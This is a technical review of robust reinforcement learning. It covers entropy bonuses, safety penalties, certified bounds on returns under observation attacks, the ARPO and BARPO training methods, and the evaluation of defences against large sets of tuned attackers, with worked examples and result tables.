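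The researchers trained agents on an empty 8-by-8 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. For each kind of entropy they used the largest bonus that cost less than 5 percent of nominal performance. They then changed the grid in three ways, testing agents from 25 random seeds:

- Long wall: a vertical wall across much of the grid, in a random column. The agents trained with state entropy did much better than those trained with policy entropy or no bonus.
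- Scattered obstacles: seven blocked cells in random places. Both kinds of entropy helped, and policy entropy had a slight advantage.
- Moved goal: the goal in a random cell. Policy entropy helped, and adding state entropy helped considerably more.

In the puck-pushing task, where three small blocks obstructed the direct route, state entropy again performed best. This fits the two-route example, since small random changes to an agent's actions are often enough to get round a single blocked cell, but a long wall removes many similar paths at once.

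The agents trained with state entropy also received some policy entropy, because training was unstable without it. To separate the two effects, Ashlag and colleagues trained one such agent for another 2 million steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy dropped significantly but its performance under perturbation hardly changed, which suggests that state entropy was responsible for most of the robustness.

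### Limits of entropy bonuses

Ashlag and colleagues prove that a bonus cannot measure exactly how much return a policy would lose under the worst change in dynamics if it depends only on the policy and the original dynamics, and not on the reward. When every step earns the same reward, changing the dynamics cannot alter the return, so such a bonus would have to be zero for every policy.

Entropy can also increase the risk of rare disasters. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, at any temperature, there are problems in which the entropy bonus lowers CVaR by an arbitrarily large amount. When the ledge has a fall rate of 5.1 percent, crossing it returns 6.94 on average and the detour returns 7. An agent trained for return alone takes the detour, so its CVaR over the worst 10 percent of episodes is 7. An agent trained with policy entropy at a temperature of 1 chooses the ledge 48.5 percent of the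 time because the two routes have nearly the same average return, and its CVaR drops to about −7.

Estimating state entropy takes many runs, which is a problem in practice. The error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/D}$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $D$ is the number of state features, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the return or the policy entropy. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many runs with two features and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

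Estimating state entropy from too few runs can encourage the wrong behaviour. With a single run per estimate, the agent gets the highest bonus for a long, winding path through as many states as possible, which it can earn by taking the same path every time. In the puck task, state entropy no longer clearly beat policy entropy when each estimate used only four runs. Nominal performance hardly changed, so a trainer would not notice the problem without testing the agent under perturbation.

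### Keeping safe actions available

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) combines policy entropy with a penalty for failure, aiming to keep the agent from failing even when its actions are noisy. In the paper, a state is viable if some policy can avoid failure from it forever, and an action is viable if it leads from one viable state to another.

In a state with $n$ viable actions, a safe policy can have an entropy of at most $\ln n$. In a grid with four moves, this limit is 1.39 on open ground and 1.10 next to a cliff, where one move leads over the edge. An entropy bonus therefore rewards the agent for keeping away from the cliff, and at higher temperatures it keeps further away. Its most likely path then leaves room for error, even though it trained without disturbances.

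The penalty is essential because the entropy bonus gives the agent no reason to avoid failure. In Massiani and colleagues' grid, the agent keeps collecting the bonus after it has fallen. They prove that a large enough penalty makes the probability of every unsafe action as small as the designer wishes, but never zero, because a maximum-entropy policy gives every action some chance. After training, they therefore take only the most likely action in each state, and they prove that this policy is safe if the penalty is high enough. At a fixed penalty, raising the temperature eventually makes the agent less safe, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature.

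They tested this by training SAC agents without noise and then adding random noise to their actions. One task rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards 40 degrees and counted 90 degrees as a failure. The other was Hopper, where the robot failed if it lost its upright posture. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs.

| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 80% of full torque | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 50% of full torque |
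|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 93 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 92 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 100 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| 1.0 | 92 | 89 | 83 |

Higher temperatures generally made the agents much more robust, but they also lowered the return. The pendulum stayed closer to upright and further from its target. Hopper moved more slowly, and in some runs it learned to stand still, which counts as a success in the table. The Hopper results also varied widely between training runs. Massiani and colleagues prove that the penalty works, but they show only by experiment that the agent withstands noise, and they did not test noise chosen by an adversary.

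This approach differs from spreading visits over many routes because the agent at the cliff needs only one route, if it has enough room to recover along the way. The penalty also avoids part of the problem with CVaR, since an agent that always takes its most likely action would choose the detour in the example above.

### Exploration for agent and adversary together

An agent that faces an adversary still has to explore, and so does the adversary. One way to improve the exploration of both is Langevin Monte Carlo, which adds random noise to each update of a network's weights $w$:

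$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla L(w) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. The weights keep moving among values that fit the data rather than settling on one. As with RARARL's output heads, the resulting Q-functions differ most where data are scarce. The noise therefore leads the agent to try actions whose value is uncertain. A policy-entropy bonus, by contrast, rewards randomness even in states the agent knows well.

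Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023) developed exploration with Langevin noise for a single agent in *Provable and Practical*. They prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the total reward lost during learning grows with the square root of the number of steps. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) had already used the idea for adversarial training in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*. Their method, MixedNE-LD, applies the noise to the two players' policies.

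In *Robust Exploration with Adversary via Langevin Monte Carlo*, Hsu and Pajic (2024) apply this sampling method to the Q-functions of both the agent and the adversary. Their method, REAL, trains the two in turn and uses Tessler and colleagues' version of the adversary, whose action sometimes replaces the agent's.

REAL was tested on a chain of 25, 50 or 75 states. The agent starts near the left end, where it can collect a reward of 0.001, and must reach the right end for a reward of 1. The adversary took over in 1 percent of steps and usually moved left. Agents with Langevin exploration generally had higher returns under attack than four other kinds of DQN agent, and training with the adversary improved the results further. The paper presents these results in graphs, averaged over ten runs.

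This is weak evidence of robustness. Moving right is the best policy with or without such rare interference, so the task mainly tests whether the agent finds the distant reward. Hsu and Pajic also tested each agent against the adversary it had trained with, so their tests cannot show whether it overfitted to that adversary. They report that REAL also did better than the alternatives in a simulation of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and when feedback from episodes arrived late.

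### Exploring towards a single distant goal

An agent can also explore widely without an entropy bonus for states or noise in its weights. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the finished task, such as a lid on a box, and no reward. The agent learned to estimate how likely an action was to lead to a given later state:

$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s_f) = \log Q(s,a,s_f) - \log\rho(s_f)$$

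The networks $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn the present situation and a possible future state $s_f$ into vectors. The product of these vectors is high when $s_f$ is a likely result of the action, compared with how common $s_f$ is overall. The networks learn this through contrastive learning, by distinguishing real future states from randomly chosen ones. The agent trained on many goals from its own data but always aimed for the final goal when it collected new data.

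Random actions did not complete any of the three arm tasks in 600,000 episodes. The agent first put the lid on the box after about 3,200 attempts on average. By then it had learned to move its hand and push objects around, and had also tried unhelpful actions such as flipping the lid over.

To test robustness, Liu and colleagues moved the lid or a peg by up to 5 centimetres along each axis, either at the start of an episode or partway through. In three of the four tests, agents that had always aimed for the final goal during training did better than agents trained on a range of easy and hard goals. The researchers suggest that better exploration taught these agents representations that carry over to unusual states.

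That explanation is the researchers' hypothesis, and their tests do not isolate it. The single-goal agents were also considerably better at the undisturbed tasks, so greater skill could explain some of their advantage. The agents also did not always explore broadly. When the researchers gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal and got stuck, leaving many states unexplored.

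### When broad coverage is worth its cost

An agent can vary its behaviour with little loss of reward when a task has several solutions of nearly equal value. On an empty grid, for example, many paths to the opposite corner are equally short. On the ledge without wind, however, an agent that takes the detour a third of the time earns 9 instead of 10. This 10 percent loss is twice what Ashlag and colleagues allowed in their experiments.

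If wind then raises the fall rate to 10 percent, the ledge is worth 4 and the mixed policy averages 5. An agent trained in this wind would always take the detour and earn 7. Varied behaviour therefore partly protects the agent when the designer does not know what will change. If the designer can simulate the likely disturbance, training on it directly is usually better.

The bonus also has to be based on the right state features. In the puck task, Ashlag and colleagues measured state entropy only from the puck's two coordinates. If they had included every joint of the arm, the agent could have earned a bonus by waving the arm, which would have taught it little about getting round an obstacle. Choosing the features, like choosing a perturbation, requires some idea of what might go wrong.

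Visiting every cell of a windless ledge can help an agent recover after a gust moves it, but only if the agent has also tried to reach the goal from those cells. It doesn't prepare the agent for persistent wind.

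## What can be proved about a trained policy

An experiment measures a policy's return under the changes that somebody thought to test, and an untested change may do more damage. A proof could rule this out, but papers on robust training use the word "guarantee" for several different claims:

- Worst-case objective: training tries to maximise the return against the strongest permitted adversary.
- Solved objective: training has found the policy that does best by this measure.
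- Certified policy: the return of this particular network cannot fall below a known value within a stated budget.

Adversarial training sets a worst-case objective, but proving that training has optimized it requires further assumptions, such as the exact calculations assumed in Tessler and colleagues' convergence proof. RARL can fail even in linear systems, and when observations are false, an optimal memoryless policy may not exist. The maximum-entropy theorem gives a lower bound on a policy's return under a set of changes, but that set is hard to translate into a force limit or a sensor error.

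A certificate comes from a calculation on the finished network, so it doesn't depend on whether training found the best policy. Certificates and attacks limit the robust return from opposite sides:

$$\text{certified bound} \;\le\; \text{robust return} \;\le\; \text{return under any permitted attack}$$

If an agent's robust return is certified to be at least 2 and the best known attack reduces its return to 6, its robust return is between 2 and 6. A stronger attack or a better proof would narrow this range.

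### Limiting the loss by limiting the change in behaviour

The smoothing penalty of Zhang and colleagues rests on a theorem about the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If a policy steps left with probability 0.60 on the true reading and 0.61 on the false one, and otherwise steps right, the distance is 0.01. They prove that

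$$\max_s\left[V^{\pi}(s) - \tilde V^{\pi}(s)\right] \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \; \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\right),$$

where $\tilde V^\pi$ is again the value under the strongest adversary and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for a single step.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is $2 \times (1 + 9{,}900) = 19{,}802$. If no false observation can change the action distribution by more than 0.01, the loss is at most about 198. But the highest possible return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the bound gives no information. To guarantee a loss of at most 50, the change would have to stay below about 0.0025. The bound is more useful over short horizons. With a discount factor of 0.9, a change of 0.01 reduces the return by at most about 1.8 out of a possible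 10.

The proof is loose, but small changes in behaviour really can be expensive. Suppose an agent walks along an endless ledge, earns 1 per step, and never steps off when it sees correctly. A false observation makes it step off with probability 0.01, after which it earns nothing. Its nominal return is 100, and its return under attack is

$$\frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 49.7.$$

A change of 0.01 has halved the return. Any bound on the loss that uses only the discount factor, the range of rewards and the change in the action distribution must hold in this case, so it cannot be below 50 here.

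The theorem uses the largest change over all states, whereas training penalises only the changes at states the agent visited. A low penalty at the end of training therefore does not establish the bound.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, apply the theorem to pruning, which removes individual weights from a network. For policies with normally distributed actions, they bound the lost return by

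$$19{,}802 \times \frac{0.4}{\sigma} \times L \times \varepsilon$$

at the same discount factor and rewards. Here $\sigma$ is the smallest spread of the action noise, and $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. They calculate $L$ from the sizes of the weights in each layer, so setting a weight to zero can't increase it. With $\sigma = 1$, $L = 1$ and a budget of 0.075, the loss is at most about 590, again out of a possible 100. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

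The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that pruning cannot raise this upper bound on the loss, so the actual loss may still rise. A network with no weights left has a bound of zero because it ignores its input, but it cannot do the task. In the experiments, moderate pruning improved the return under attack by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6, but on Walker2d that return collapsed once more than half the weights were removed.

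### Certifying actions with bounds on the network

For a policy that always takes its top-rated action, the total variation distance is either 0 or 1. The theorem's upper bound on the loss is therefore 0 if no permitted observation changes the action in any state, and 19,802 if even one does. For such policies it is more useful to check individual actions by calculating bounds on the network's outputs.

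Interval bounds are the simplest way to do this. The calculation passes the range of possible inputs through the network one layer at a time. To find the lowest output of a linear layer, it combines the lowest inputs where the weights are positive with the highest inputs where they are negative, and it does the opposite for the highest output. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so any negative end of the range becomes zero.

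For example, let $x$ be the agent's measured distance from the edge. A small network calculates

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad g = h_1 - h_2 + 0.2,$$

and the agent walks straight on if $g$ is positive. The true distance is 1 and the adversary can change the reading by 0.05, so $x$ is between 0.95 and 1.05. Then $h_1$ is between 0.90 and 1.10, $h_2$ is between 0.95 and 1.05, and $g$ is at least $0.90 - 1.05 + 0.2 = 0.05$. No permitted reading can change the action.

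With a budget of 0.1, the same calculation gives a minimum of $0.8 - 1.1 + 0.2 = -0.1$, so it cannot certify the action. The action is still safe, because $g = x - 0.8$ throughout this range and never falls below 0.1. The calculation combined the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although no single reading produces both. Such errors can accumulate over many layers. Zhang and colleagues use convex relaxations, which preserve some of the relationships between units and so give tighter bounds.

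*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes an early method of this kind, CARRL. It calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all the true states that could have produced an observation, then takes the action with the highest bound. This guards against the worst Q-value the network could give, but if the network has learned a wrong value for an action, the bound is wrong too.

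Training can also make a network easy to certify. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents with their smoothness penalty, either using gradients to search for the worst observation or using convex relaxation to calculate an upper bound on the penalty. They attacked the agents with a budget of 1/255. Each cell below gives the return under attack and the share of actions they could prove would not change.

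| Game | Trained with gradient search | Trained with network bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 0% | 21.0 / 100% |
| Freeway | 23.7 / 0% | 30.0 / 100% |
| BankHeist | 1006 / 0% | 1232 / 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 / 0% | 44,732 / 47.5% |

Both agents got a perfect score on Pong under attack, but only the one trained with network bounds had a certificate. The agent trained with gradient search may be equally robust, and the calculation may be too loose to prove it. Training with network bounds lowered nominal return on Freeway (30.0 against 33.9) but had little or no effect on it in the other games.

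If every action in an episode is certified, the attacked episode is identical to the normal one and its return is certain. Every action was certified in the tested episodes of Pong and Freeway. On BankHeist, an episode of 1,000 steps would have about 16 uncertified actions. If the adversary could force one of two actions at each of those steps, there would be up to 65,536 sequences, and many would lead to unchecked states. On RoadRunner, the attacks did not lower the agent's return, but more than half of its actions had no certificate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a certified return is out of reach for most reinforcement learning tasks.

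### Certifying returns with added noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. The agent adds random noise to each observation before the policy receives it, which partly hides the adversary's changes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, for example, a reading the adversary has shifted by 10 centimetres looks much like an ordinary noisy one, so the shift cannot change the policy's behaviour very much, whatever network it uses.

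Kumar and colleagues turned this idea into a bound on an agent's return in 2021, in a method called policy smoothing. Suppose that the noisy policy succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and all the adversary's changes over the episode have a combined $\ell_2$ size of at most $\varepsilon$. The probability of success under attack is then at least

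$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound holds even if the adversary watches the episode and decides as it goes along how to spend its budget.

Suppose the noisy agent with $\sigma = 0.2$ crosses the ledge safely 98 percent of the time. Its nominal return is 8.8, and the guarantees are as follows.

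| Total budget | Guaranteed success rate | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 52% | −18.7 |

The guarantee applies only to the agent with noise added, which may perform worse than the original agent. More noise makes $\varepsilon/\sigma$ smaller but usually lowers $p$ too, so the designer has to compromise.

The total budget is much stricter than the budgets in the earlier experiments. On Hopper, the adversary could change each of 11 numbers by 0.075 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, those changes have a combined size of up to

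$$0.075 \times \sqrt{11 \times 1{,}000} \approx 7.9.$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, the total budget of the attacks that ATLA agents faced is almost 40 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the guaranteed success rate is practically zero. A smoothing certificate for a total budget of 0.4 therefore gives no useful guarantee against those attacks.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use smoothing to certify both actions and returns. For actions, their method averages the Q-values over the noise, and the averages can change only gradually as the observation changes. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the top action cannot change while the perturbation is smaller than

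$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right].$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and averages of 0.8 and 0.6, this radius is about 0.06.

CROP certifies a return in two ways. Global smoothing runs many noisy episodes and calculates a statistical lower bound from their returns. Local smoothing uses the action certificates to find which actions an adversary could cause at each step, then follows every resulting sequence to find the lowest return. Local smoothing can give a tighter bound, but the number of sequences may grow very quickly, as in the BankHeist example. Wu, Li and colleagues applied CROP to existing robust training methods in two Atari games, a highway driving task and the pole-balancing task CartPole.

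### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

A certified mean return can still hide a small chance of disaster. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang published lower bounds for exponential utility with a negative $\beta$, which gives extra weight to bad episodes. They build on ReCePS, a certification method for mean returns, and calculate the bound in four steps:

1. Run the noisy policy without an attack and record $e^{\beta G}$ for the return $G$ of each episode.
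2. Replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to handle. It contains every distribution of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one.
3. Find the worst distribution in this set. The problem has an equivalent form with only two unknown numbers, which standard software can solve.
4. Estimate the result again from a larger sample of episodes and subtract a margin for sampling error, so that the bound holds with 99 percent confidence.

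The proof assumes that the adversary changes only the agent's first observation. Li, Panda and Xiang argue that this captures long-term effects because the first action influences everything that follows. However, an adversary that can wait until the agent is at the most dangerous point of the ledge is a different threat. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, proved that their problem reduces to an attack on the first step.

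For attacks with a limited $\ell_1$ size, the distance in step 2 is the total variation distance, with a limit of

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

A limit of 0 allows no change, and a limit of 1 allows any distribution. The table gives the values of this formula for the noise levels used in the experiments.

| Task | Noise $\sigma$ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
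| Lunar Lander | 0.05 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Machine replacement | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, a budget of 0.5 already allows practically any mixture of the episodes that the noisy policy can produce, so the bound depends almost entirely on the worst of them.

Li, Panda and Xiang trained policies with different values of $\beta$ and compared their certified bounds, which the paper shows only as curves. Policies trained to be risk-averse generally had higher bounds than risk-neutral ones, even when the certificate was for the mean return. The advantage was clearest at large budgets, perhaps because the worst episodes matter most there. However, too much risk aversion lowered the bounds. On Lunar Lander, the bounds for the mean return improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse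 at −0.8. The bounds rose and fell similarly on the other two tasks.

The machine replacement task suggests why moderate caution helps. A machine's wear is measured from 0 to 10. The agent can repair the machine early at a cost of 2, but must pay 5 once wear reaches 9. The best policy repairs the machine when wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. This leaves a margin before failure if a misread sensor delays a repair. If the threshold is too low, the agent pays for unnecessary repairs.

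### Whether robustness has to reduce nominal return

In many of the experiments so far, agents gave up some nominal return to become more robust. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that with false observations this is usually unnecessary. They limit the adversary to observations that share the true state's best action:

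$$B^*(s) = \left\{\hat s \in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\right\}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best nominal policy. Under this restriction, they prove that the best nominal policy is also the best robust one. This holds because an attacked agent cannot earn more than the best nominal return, and the best nominal policy still earns that return under attack, since the adversary cannot change its actions.

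The ledge with positions $L$ and $R$ breaks this condition because the two positions require opposite steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that such states make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks, and they support this with experiments using gradient-based attacks.

How rare these states are depends on the budget. If the best action switches at ten points along a line of length 1, a budget of 0.005 puts up to 10 percent of positions within reach of a switch. A small share of states, such as those at the edge of a cliff, can also account for most of the danger.

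Continuous actions are a greater difficulty, because the theory assumes a finite number of actions. With finitely many actions, neighbouring states often have the same best action. When an agent balances a pole with a motor, however, the best torque may differ with every change in tilt. The set $B^*(s)$ then contains little besides the true state, so the theorem holds only because the adversary can do almost nothing.

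Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces fragile agents, even if the best nominal policy is already robust, because it makes the error in the Q-function small on average, while robustness requires the largest error to be small. Suppose a Q-function has an error of 20 in one state out of 1,000 and none in the others. Its average error is 0.02, but an adversary that can make the agent observe that one state can exploit the full error. If the error is at most $e$ everywhere, the agent chooses correctly wherever the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than $2e$.

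The largest error corresponds to the $\ell_\infty$ norm, hence "infinity measurement error" in the title. This error is hard to calculate for a neural network, so Li, Zhang and colleagues train on an approximation. They report that their versions of DQN and PPO, called CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO, earn high returns both with and without attack. Reducing an approximation of the largest error does not prove that the error itself is small, so this argument does not certify these agents.

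### How a strong adversary obstructs training

Even if one policy is best by both measures, training may not find it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, first released in December 2025. They compare ordinary PPO with adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO), which trains against the strongest adversary it can find.

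They prove that after $K$ updates of ARPO,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \nabla_\theta \tilde V(\theta_k)\right\rVert^2 \le 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}} + \frac{2L_{\theta\vartheta}^2\,\delta}{\mu}.$$

The left side is the average squared gradient of the return under the strongest adversary. The first term on the right shrinks with more training. In that term, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the updates, $\Delta$ is how much the initial policy could improve, and $L$ limits how abruptly the gradient changes. The second term depends on $\delta$, which measures how far the adversary falls short of the strongest one, and does not shrink with more training. The proof also assumes that the adversary's objective curves upwards by at least $\mu$ near its solution, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

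Even under these assumptions, the result does not guarantee that the policy is close to optimal. A small gradient means only that the policy is on a flat part of the objective, which could be the global maximum or a much lower local maximum.

Li, Lv and colleagues suggest that strong adversaries create additional poor local optima. For example, a robot might be able to move from a slow gait to a fast one only through an intermediate gait. If the adversary can disrupt the intermediate gait, training may get stuck at the slow one, even though the slow and fast gaits are both robust.

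| Gait | No adversary | Strongest adversary | Weaker adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Intermediate | 7 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The fast gait is best in every column. Without an adversary, gradual improvements lead from the slow gait to the fast one. Against the strongest adversary, any step away from the slow gait lowers the return, so training stops there. A weaker adversary also penalises the intermediate gait, but training can still reach the fast one.

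In a problem with two states and two actions, Li, Lv and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies led to a poor solution of this kind. They also proved that on some problems ARPO can settle on a robust policy whose nominal return, measured from the worst possible return, is less than half that of the policy ordinary training finds.

Their remedy, BARPO, gives the adversary a different goal. Instead of looking for the observation that lowers the return most, it looks for the one that changes the policy's action distribution most:

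$$\max_\theta \; V^{\pi_\theta \circ \nu} \quad \text{where} \quad \nu(s) = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat s)\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues' smoothing penalty uses the same divergence, but in BARPO the agent acts on the false observation and learns from the result. A large change in behaviour may be harmless, so BARPO's adversary is usually weaker than ARPO's. The full method also includes the ordinary PPO objective, which Li, Lv and colleagues call guidance.

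The tests of these methods used four robots and the same budgets as ATLA. The table gives the nominal return and the lowest average return under six kinds of attack. Each figure comes from the median agent of 17.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
| PPO with smoothing | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
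| WocaR | 3629 / 1171 | 4226 / 1064 | 4723 / 2270 | 4069 / 1830 |
| ARPO | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| ARPO with guidance | 3699 / 1130 | 4206 / 2496 | 4997 / 1086 | 5390 / 1185 |
| BARPO | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

ARPO's nominal return was 32 to 72 percent lower than PPO's. BARPO recovered nearly all of that difference and had the highest worst-case return on every robot. Its nominal return was 4 percent below PPO's on HalfCheetah and 7 percent below on Ant.

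Guidance accounts for part of this improvement. Adding it to ARPO, with the same adversary, raised the nominal return on Ant from 1709 to 5390 but lowered the worst-case return from 1648 to 1185. BARPO without guidance provides the clearest evidence for the explanation about low peaks. It differs from ARPO only in its adversary, yet its nominal returns were 75 to 156 percent higher and its worst-case returns 4 to 209 percent higher. These gains fit the idea that the strongest adversary blocks the way to better policies, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that an agent learns little while a strong adversary keeps its returns low.

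Guidance involved some trade-off for BARPO as well, even with the weaker adversary. It improved nominal returns, especially on HalfCheetah and Ant, but lowered worst-case returns on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

The comparison leaves out agents trained with learned adversaries, such as PA-ATLA. Sun and colleagues tested PA-ATLA at the same budgets, and the lower of its two returns under attack was higher than BARPO's worst-case return on every robot except Walker2d. However, PA-ATLA faced only two kinds of attack and BARPO faced six, so we cannot tell from these results which method is better.

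If the conditions of Li, Zhang and colleagues' theorem held for these robots, some policy would combine the highest nominal return with no loss under attack. BARPO's agents lost between 34 and 64 percent of their nominal return in the worst case. Either training is still far from that policy or these tasks don't meet the conditions, and we can't tell which from measured returns alone.

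## How robustness is tested and where it fails to carry over

Researchers cannot certify a return for most deep policies, so they usually attack the trained policy and report the lowest return they find. This figure is only an upper bound on the robust return, because a stronger attacker may exist. Adding attackers can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged, so a more thorough search can make the same policy look less robust.

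Suppose that 2 percent of the possible attacker settings, such as learning rates, produce an attacker that can make the agent fall. A test with 30 randomly chosen settings has a 55 percent chance of including none of these successful settings. With 432 settings, the chance is about 1 in 6,000.

Sampling error has the opposite effect. Each attacker's result is an average over a limited number of episodes, so the lowest of several hundred results is probably a little too low. Rerunning the strongest attacker on fresh episodes corrects this.

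### Tuning the attacker to each agent

The strongest attacks on observations are learned, so they depend on their training settings. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained agents with six defences and attacked each defence with PA-AD in 432 settings. They listed the most damaging 5 percent of settings for each defence, about 22, and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of settings two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. For example, two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1.

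The similarity was low, so an attacker tuned against one defence may be a poor test of another. Reusing old attacker settings can make a new defence look stronger than it is.

In their main test, Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to about 200 in earlier work. These comprised 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 of the type that ATLA trains against, and 432 Robust SARSA attackers, which learn a Q-function for the agent and look for observations that lead it to take low-valued actions. The search grids imply 776 settings with three random seeds each.

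Averaging over so many attackers can obscure an agent's failures against the worst ones. In a comparison of five agents, one that failed catastrophically against some attackers ranked above one with no such failures by both mean and median. Andam and colleagues therefore report the minimum and the CVaR, which here is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of attackers instead of episodes.

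### Estimating attacked returns from ordinary episodes

One of the six defences was their own method, adversarial importance sampling (Advis). It estimates how an agent would perform under attack from episodes in which nobody attacked it:

1. Use convex relaxation to calculate the range that the agent's average action could take for any observation within the budget.
2. Give each recorded action a worst-case probability. If the action turned out better than usual for its state, choose the average action in the range that makes it least likely. Otherwise, choose the one that makes it most likely.
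3. Multiply the ratios of worst-case to original probability over the steps of the episode:

$$\rho_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

4. Weight the recorded returns by these products to estimate the return under attack, and train the policy to raise the estimate or bring it closer to the nominal return.

RADIAL uses the same worst-case probabilities as Advis but treats each step separately. Advis multiplies the probabilities, so it can account for attacks that continue over several steps, and it needs no second policy or extra critic.

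On a one-step ledge with a fall rate of 2 percent, suppose that a false observation can raise the rate to 5 percent. Recorded falls get a weight of $0.05/0.02 = 2.5$ and safe crossings one of $0.95/0.98 \approx 0.97$, so the estimate is

$$0.02 \times 2.5 \times (-50) + 0.98 \times 0.97 \times 10 \approx 7.0,$$

which is the correct return under attack. But a batch of 100 crossings has a 13 percent chance of containing no fall, and the estimate is then 9.7. Like CVaR, Advis can only reweight failures that the agent has already experienced.

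Long episodes are also a problem because the ratios are multiplied across steps. If the ratio is 0.98 at each of 1,000 steps, the product is about two billionths, so the episode contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Andam and colleagues therefore split episodes into shorter windows, raise the budget gradually during training, and use estimators that divide by the sum of the weights. The estimate is also approximate because step 2 can use a different false observation for each possible action in the same state, which no real attacker could do.

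The table gives each method's nominal return, followed by its lowest return under any of the three kinds of attack. The attack budgets are the usual ones for these robots.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with smoothing | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5401 / 343 | 3261 / 869 | 6132 / 222 |
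| PA-ATLA | 4294 / 1934 | 3106 / 615 | 5781 / 1624 |
| WocaR | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4781 / 4111 | 2600 / 1569 | 4627 / 2155 |

Advis ranks first on all three robots, but its nominal return on Hopper is the lowest of the six methods. Its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah is 83 points, far less than the variation between episodes. On Walker2d, it beats smoothing when results are averaged over the most damaging 2 percent of attackers, but smoothing does better when the average covers a larger share.

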